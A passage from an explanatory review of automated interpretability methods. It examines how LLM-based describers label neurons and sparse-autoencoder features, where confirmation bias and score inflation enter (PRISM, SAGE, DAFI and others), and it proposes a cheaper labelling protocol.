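- a person's name containing "ib" (score 0.89)
- International Business Machines and cystic fibrosis (0.99)
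- financial institutions, people's names and technical terms for medical scans (0.58)

The words "fibrosis" and "IBM" both contain the letters "ib", though "IBM" has them in capitals. If the feature responds to those letters wherever they occur, it has one meaning, and the clusters only reflect the subjects of the texts. A measure of similarity between labels would still count the two as very different, because one is a lung disease and the other a computer company.

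The same doubt applies to neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which Kopf and colleagues use to introduce their method, PRISM. OpenAI had put this neuron on a list headed "possibly monosemantic?", but Kopf and colleagues describe it as previously labelled monosemantic. PRISM's labels for it include "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods", "Personal experiences or opinions" and indefinite articles before various kinds of noun. These three labels each score at least 0.98.

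The indefinite article could connect the clusters, as in "a dozen", "a week ago" and "a lovely meal". The average activation was also highest for the cluster about articles, at 0.75 compared with 0.46 and 0.42 for the others. Gemini was less likely to give a label such as "the word 'a'" because its instructions told it to look for overarching concepts and not to list the marked words or quote from the texts. The high scores don't show which words activated the neuron, because the researchers asked for test texts of 512 words and averaged the activations over each one.

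A more direct test would check the labels separately. Researchers could write opinions without "a" or "an", and sentences with "a" or "an" that express no opinion and mention no quantity. If only the second group activates the neuron, the "a" or "an" label is enough, but if both groups do, the neuron responds to at least two things. The same approach would work for the "ib" feature, using texts about IBM that refer to it only as "the company".

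Several clusters are good evidence of several concepts when each label predicts activations that the best single description misses. This requires more than differently worded labels, and neither method checks it. PRISM tests each label against random text but not against the other four. NeuronScope refines each label separately, so two labels could cover the same inputs.

Clustering can also hide a meaning. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that with a fixed number of clusters, the labels may miss some of a unit's concepts, even the most important ones. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 excerpts have a second meaning. With only five clusters, those ten will probably join a much larger group, and if their activations are weak, none of them will be among the 20 excerpts that Gemini receives.

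Neither study reports testing its method on units that have no meaning to find. Kopf and colleagues shuffled the texts and the labels but kept the same units, and Liu and colleagues report no random control. Researchers could test either method on random directions, which the BERT researchers used, or on a network with random weights, which Heap and colleagues used for the scores. If random directions also produced five dissimilar labels or an average of five "meanings", those results would be weak evidence that a real neuron is polysemantic, and even weaker evidence that its old label had ignored anything.

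## Safeguards and what trials of them show

A safeguard against confirmation bias can change what evidence a describing model receives, how it interprets that evidence or when it stops. To test one, researchers need to run the same model with and without the safeguard, then judge the labels by a measure that the safeguard wasn't designed to improve. Comparisons of ways to sample examples come closest to such a trial. Reported scores are higher for systems that revise labels after failed tests, but often on the same measure that guided the revision. Having a second model describe results without being shown the hypothesis targets confirmation bias most directly, but it is still supported only by its plausibility, not by trial results.

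### Searching for counterexamples

In its 2023 project, OpenAI tried using counterexamples to improve GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. After GPT-4 had labeled a neuron, the researchers asked it for possible counterexamples, recorded the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the label based on the results. OpenAI reported that this raised scores, but its announcement doesn't give the size of the gain.

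Revision adds new evidence after the first guess, which a one-pass pipeline otherwise lacks. It should work best on labels that are too broad. If a neuron responds only to blue but is labelled "colours", GPT-4 can expose the error just by testing "red". If the label is "the colour blue" and the neuron also responds to weekdays, GPT-4 has to test weekdays without any hint that they matter, and it is much more likely to try "navy" or "red".

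The revision was based on activations and evaluated with the simulation score, so the two steps were at least partly separate. Scoring on the usual mix of top and random excerpts barely penalises broad labels, so the score may understate the benefit of narrowing them. The score may also overstate the value of counterexamples, because more examples of any kind might help the describer write a better label. Comparing revision using counterexamples with revision using the same number of ordinary extra sentences would separate the effect of counterexamples from that of having more examples.

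Each revision needs at least two more GPT-4 calls, one for the counterexamples and one for the new label. Revising the labels of all 307,200 neurons once would therefore take more than 600,000 calls, not counting any rescoring.

### Weaker examples and silent ones

Changing which examples the describer reads costs almost nothing. In the pipeline of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens each. The researchers compared three ways of choosing them:

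| Excerpts | What the labels were like |
|---|---|
| The strongest only | often concise and accurate for the strongest excerpts, but missed the rest |
| Random activating excerpts | covered more varied text, sometimes at the expense of the strongest excerpts |
| Some from each tenth of the activations, ranked by strength | sometimes too broad to be meaningful |

The comparison is fair because only the sample changed and the scores were not used to write the labels. It supports the earlier argument that top examples lead to narrow labels, but it also shows that a wider sample can replace one error with another.

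The made-up unit with meanings A and B suggests why. Forty excerpts spread evenly over the tenths would include 10 with A and 30 with B. A describer that must return one short label can either ignore one meaning or find a phrase vague enough to cover both. Clustering methods avoid this problem by asking for several labels. Some prompts make it worse. EleutherAI tried a prompt that had the describer reason in steps, including writing down "general shared features of the text examples". With a mixed sample, that step encourages the describer to look for one theme when there are two.

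A sample of 40 also reduces the risk of missing a meaning by chance. Forty random draws would miss a meaning with a 10% share about 1.5% of the time, compared with 12% for 20 draws. But no sampling rule can recover a meaning that the text doesn't contain. When the researchers ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B in pieces of 256 tokens, 15% of the features in a large autoencoder never activated. That fell to 5% with pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder.

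The pipeline uses non-activating excerpts to score labels but gives the describer only activating ones. The non-activating excerpts could help the describer too. *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), a set of National Taiwan University lecture slides on the OpenAI project, gives a simple example. The describer labels a neuron as detecting "all" when given only strongly activating sentences, but changes the label to "not all" when also given sentences that don't activate the neuron.

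Random silent text would rarely be so useful, because most of it has nothing to do with the label. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore looked for silent sentences that closely resemble activating ones. They report that these were better at proving labels wrong, and that a describer produced better labels when it refined them through a branching series of revisions. Close silent sentences help only with labels that are too broad. They could not expose the label "A", because the evidence against it is text that *activates* the unit.

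### A describer that doesn't know the hypothesis

MAIA's image describer, which Atkinson and Feucht list among its tools, is a new instance of GPT-4V that doesn't receive the agent's hypothesis, so the hypothesis can't influence its descriptions. An equivalent tool for explaining language models would give a new instance of the explainer model the test sentences and their activations but not the current label.

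The precaution makes sense because the viewers in the videotape experiment could not have rated the child according to her family's wealth if nobody had told them about it. But MAIA's developers tested removing image generation and top examples, not removing the describer. Two fresh copies of Claude gave the Qwen "self-disclaimer" feature a different label, which is suggestive at best because the comparison didn't hold everything else constant.

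Even a perfectly impartial description would leave room for bias. MAIA chooses the images, decides whether to request a description, and interprets it with the hypothesis already in context. If MAIA requests descriptions only after surprising results, the tool could add to the bias, because contrary evidence would get an extra check that supporting evidence does not.

A describer that isn't told the hypothesis may also leave out the detail needed to test it. Given an image of a dog in a bowtie, it might write "a brown dog on grass", which is accurate but useless for testing the hypothesis "bowties". The agent could ask it to list every visible object, which would make the answer longer, or ask about the bowtie, which would reveal the hypothesis.

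### Choosing among many labels

A pipeline can avoid depending on one early guess by generating many labels and keeping the best. Choi and colleagues did this with 25 candidates for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the descriptions, which made the method cheap to run. They report that the descriptions match a human expert's on automated metrics.

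The 25 labels all come from top examples, which limits their variety. If none of those examples contains B, all 25 labels will probably describe A. Even a label of "A or B" may only tie with "A" on the usual mix of top and random excerpts. That mix can also give a perfect score to a label that is too broad, so choosing the highest-scoring label does not reliably remove either kind of error.

Choosing the label with the highest score also inflates that score. Suppose 25 labels are equally good, each with a true score of 0.50, and measured scores typically vary by 0.05 around that. The best of the 25 will appear to score about 0.60. This happens even with text the describer hasn't seen, if the same text is used to choose the winner and to report its score. Reporting the winner's score on a second set of unseen text prevents the inflation.

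Agreement with a human expert on automated metrics is limited evidence because the labels were selected using a metric of that type. A better test would compare the first of the 25 labels with the selected one in an audit like Huang and colleagues'.

### SAGE

Some agents released since MAIA revise their labels after measured failures. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, had GPT-5 write four hypotheses about an SAE feature from its ten strongest excerpts and then test each one. For every hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature strongly, and the measured activation leads to one of four decisions:

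- *Accept* the hypothesis if the text activates the feature strongly, as predicted.
- *Refine* it if the result matches only partly.
- *Refute*, which, despite its name, keeps the hypothesis and tries a different text after a result that directly contradicts it.
- *Reject* the hypothesis if repeated tests fail.

Under SAGE's rules, one strong activation can be enough to accept a hypothesis, but it takes repeated failures to reject one. People show much the same asymmetry. Trying another text after a single failure is reasonable, since the first may have been badly written. A single success calls for the same caution, but the rules provide for it only at a later review, when GPT-5 should check that each hypothesis has been tested at least two or three times.

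SAGE is encouraged but not required to test inputs outside its labels. Its instructions call for at least one hypothesis about what should *not* activate the feature, and the reviewer can suggest further negative tests. The published labels show that SAGE does run some negative tests. One label covers "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" and excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster". Neuronpedia labeled another feature as English contractions ending in "n't", but SAGE found no activation on "won't" or "don't" and settled on "can't".

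Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method, using GPT-5 and the same top examples for both. They tested ten features from each of four layers per model, in three models. *Generative accuracy* is the share of new sentences written from a label that activate the feature at more than half its highest known activation. *Predictive accuracy* is a simulation score on unseen excerpts with high, medium and low activations. Averaged over the 12 layers, SAGE scored 0.59 for generative accuracy and 0.71 for predictive accuracy, compared with 0.30 and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

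SAGE's larger gain is on generative accuracy, the measure closest to what it does. Its main loop writes sentences that should activate a feature strongly, and generative accuracy tests how well a label helps a model write such sentences. The measure can also give a complete label a lower score than a partial one. For the two-meaning unit, sentences written from "A" would all reach 10 and score 1. If half the sentences written from "A or B" were about B, that half would reach only 5. Sentences must exceed half of 10 to count, so the fuller label would score 0.5.

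Predictive accuracy is a better guide because it includes weaker activations, and the gain of 0.07 suggests that SAGE's labels are somewhat better. The cause is less clear. SAGE wrote several hypotheses, used many more calls and could return longer labels, any of which might have helped without the tests. Running SAGE with the activations shuffled between test sentences would show how much it gains from the test results.

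### DAFI

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind NeuronScope, went further in *From Input to Output* by scoring labels on inputs just outside what the labels describe. Their agent, DAFI, was released in September 2026 and runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It describes what activates an SAE feature, what amplifying the feature does to the output, and how the two are connected.

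To check the description of the inputs, DeepSeek writes some prompts that the label covers and some near misses that it doesn't. Coverage is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and boundary rejection is the share of the second group that doesn't. The Input score combines them:

Input score = 2 × coverage × boundary rejection / (coverage + boundary rejection)

DAFI revises whichever part of the description fails its test, for up to ten rounds. It stops when every part passes or when it makes no further progress, then returns the best version from any round. The input label passes only if coverage and boundary rejection are each at least 0.8.

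To pass under these rules, an agent that had tested "the colour blue" only on skies and denim would also have to try something outside the label. But the near misses are close in meaning to the label, and a feature's second meaning may not be. For "the colour blue", DeepSeek would probably write about purple or green, which would not reveal that the feature also responds to an unrelated idea such as Tuesday. If a feature responds to both A and B, the label "A" would get a perfect Input score unless a near miss happened to contain B, and nothing would prompt DAFI to revise the label.

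DAFI's guide to repairs has another weakness:

| Failed test | Suggested repairs |
|---|---|
| Prompts covered by the label don't activate the feature | narrow the label to the observed pattern; write new prompts |
| Near misses do activate the feature | add explicit exclusions; write harder near misses |

The first repair, adding an exclusion, suits a label that is too broad. In the second row, an input outside the label has activated the feature, which usually means the label is too narrow, so excluding that input would make the label less accurate. An exclusion would help only if the near miss fell inside a loosely worded label and the feature didn't respond to others like it. The agent can choose other repairs, but neither of these widens the label.

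Both repairs change the test as well as the label, so a label can pass because its new prompts were easier. Suppose a label's true coverage and boundary rejection are each 0.7, and every round tries ten new prompts of each type. The label would have about a 15% chance of passing by luck in one round, a 27% chance of passing at least once in two rounds, and an 80% chance in ten. In one experiment on a Qwen model, DAFI averaged about 1.5 rounds per feature, so the practical risk is probably nearer the lower end of this range.

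The results for the input labels were:

| System | Features | Input score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | 0.80 million |
| DAFI, before revision | 100 | 82.1% | not reported separately |
| DAFI, after revision | 100 | 91.4% | 0.76 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 3.08 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 13.30 million |

(Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent, which Liu and colleagues instructed to do the same task. DAFI's and Claude Code's token counts include the work on outputs.)

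DAFI finished 13.1 points ahead of SAGE. Its labels were 3.8 points ahead before any revision, and the other 9.3 points came during revision. The 9.3 points come from comparing labels before and after revision on a score that DAFI, unlike SAGE, is designed to raise. A control that ran the same number of rounds without the failed results, and also kept the best version, would show how much of the 9.3 points came from the feedback.

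Liu and colleagues tested for bias from using DeepSeek as its own judge. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judge the descriptions of outputs and of the connection without seeing DeepSeek's scores. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for outputs and 80.4% for the connection. The input labels had no second judge. Their scores depend on real activations, so DeepSeek can't pass a label on its own judgment alone, but it does choose the test sentences. Having another model write new prompts for the final labels would be a simple check.

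DAFI can also store successful repairs as written advice for use on later features. After it had worked through 120 features, its pass rate on a fixed set of other features had risen from 58% to 92%, with most of the gain coming in the first 20. The advice clearly helps DAFI pass, perhaps by improving how it investigates features, how it satisfies the tests, or both.

The most promising part of DAFI for finding a second meaning may be an optional tool that doesn't depend on any hypothesis. It puts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records the feature's activation. For a unit that responds to blue and to weekdays, this would test "Tuesday" whether or not anyone had thought of it. (It would still miss meanings that need a longer context, and an agent that read only the top of the resulting list could overlook a weaker one.)

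DAFI reached an Input score of 88.5% when it started from this tool and 91.4% when it started from Neuronpedia's examples. The Input score gives little credit for finding an unrelated second meaning, so the lower score doesn't mean the tool is a worse guard against narrow labels. Liu and colleagues describe two cases in which the tool revealed activating tokens or contexts missing from the available examples.

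### A protocol for the two-meaning unit

None of these safeguards covers every way that the label "A" could be wrongly accepted, but a few of them can be combined with little extra work. For the same million tokens, with 1,000 strong activations on A and 3,000 weaker ones on B, a researcher could set half of the text aside before starting.

1. Rank the activating tokens in the first half by strength and cut them into four equal bands. Give a describer five excerpts from each band and allow it to write more than one label. The top band contains only A and the other three contain only B. (One call.)
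2. Suppose the describer still answers "A" and dismisses the weaker excerpts as noise. Draw 20 new activating excerpts at random and have a fresh copy of the model list those that "A" doesn't cover. About 15 will be B. In a separate call, have it write ten near misses, to check that "A" isn't too broad. (Two calls.)
3. Give the uncovered excerpts to another copy that hasn't seen the label. It should answer "B". (One call.)
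4. Score "A", "B" and "A or B" by detection on ten activating and ten silent excerpts from the unused half. If the scoring model makes no mistakes, their expected accuracies are 0.63, 0.88 and 1. (Three calls.)
5. Store the rejected labels with the results that counted against them. (No calls.)

Step 2 does the most to prevent confirmation bias, because the random draw shows B to a model regardless of what the first describer believed. Step 3 keeps the old label from influencing how the new evidence is read. Step 4 chooses the winner, so anyone publishing the winner's score should recalculate it on other excerpts.

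Keeping a record wouldn't improve the first label, but it would let a later user see that "A" had failed and why. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that tests competing hypotheses and leaves a record that others can audit. They report better labels than a one-pass method, but they tested the agent as a whole, so the benefit of keeping the record is still only plausible.

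The protocol takes seven calls, compared with one for a one-pass pipeline. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* put the price of one-pass labels at $200 per million features in 2024, so seven calls of similar size would have cost about $1,400. DAFI is far more expensive. At 0.76 million tokens per feature, it would need nearly 19 billion tokens for the 24,576 features of the GPT-2 Small layer on Neuronpedia. Researchers could reasonably use the cheaper protocol on every feature and run an agent such as DAFI only on the features they intend to rely on.

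The protocol has not been tested as a whole, and it would work less well for rarer meanings. If B made up only 1% of the activating tokens, the 40 activating excerpts in the first two steps would include no example of it about two times in three.
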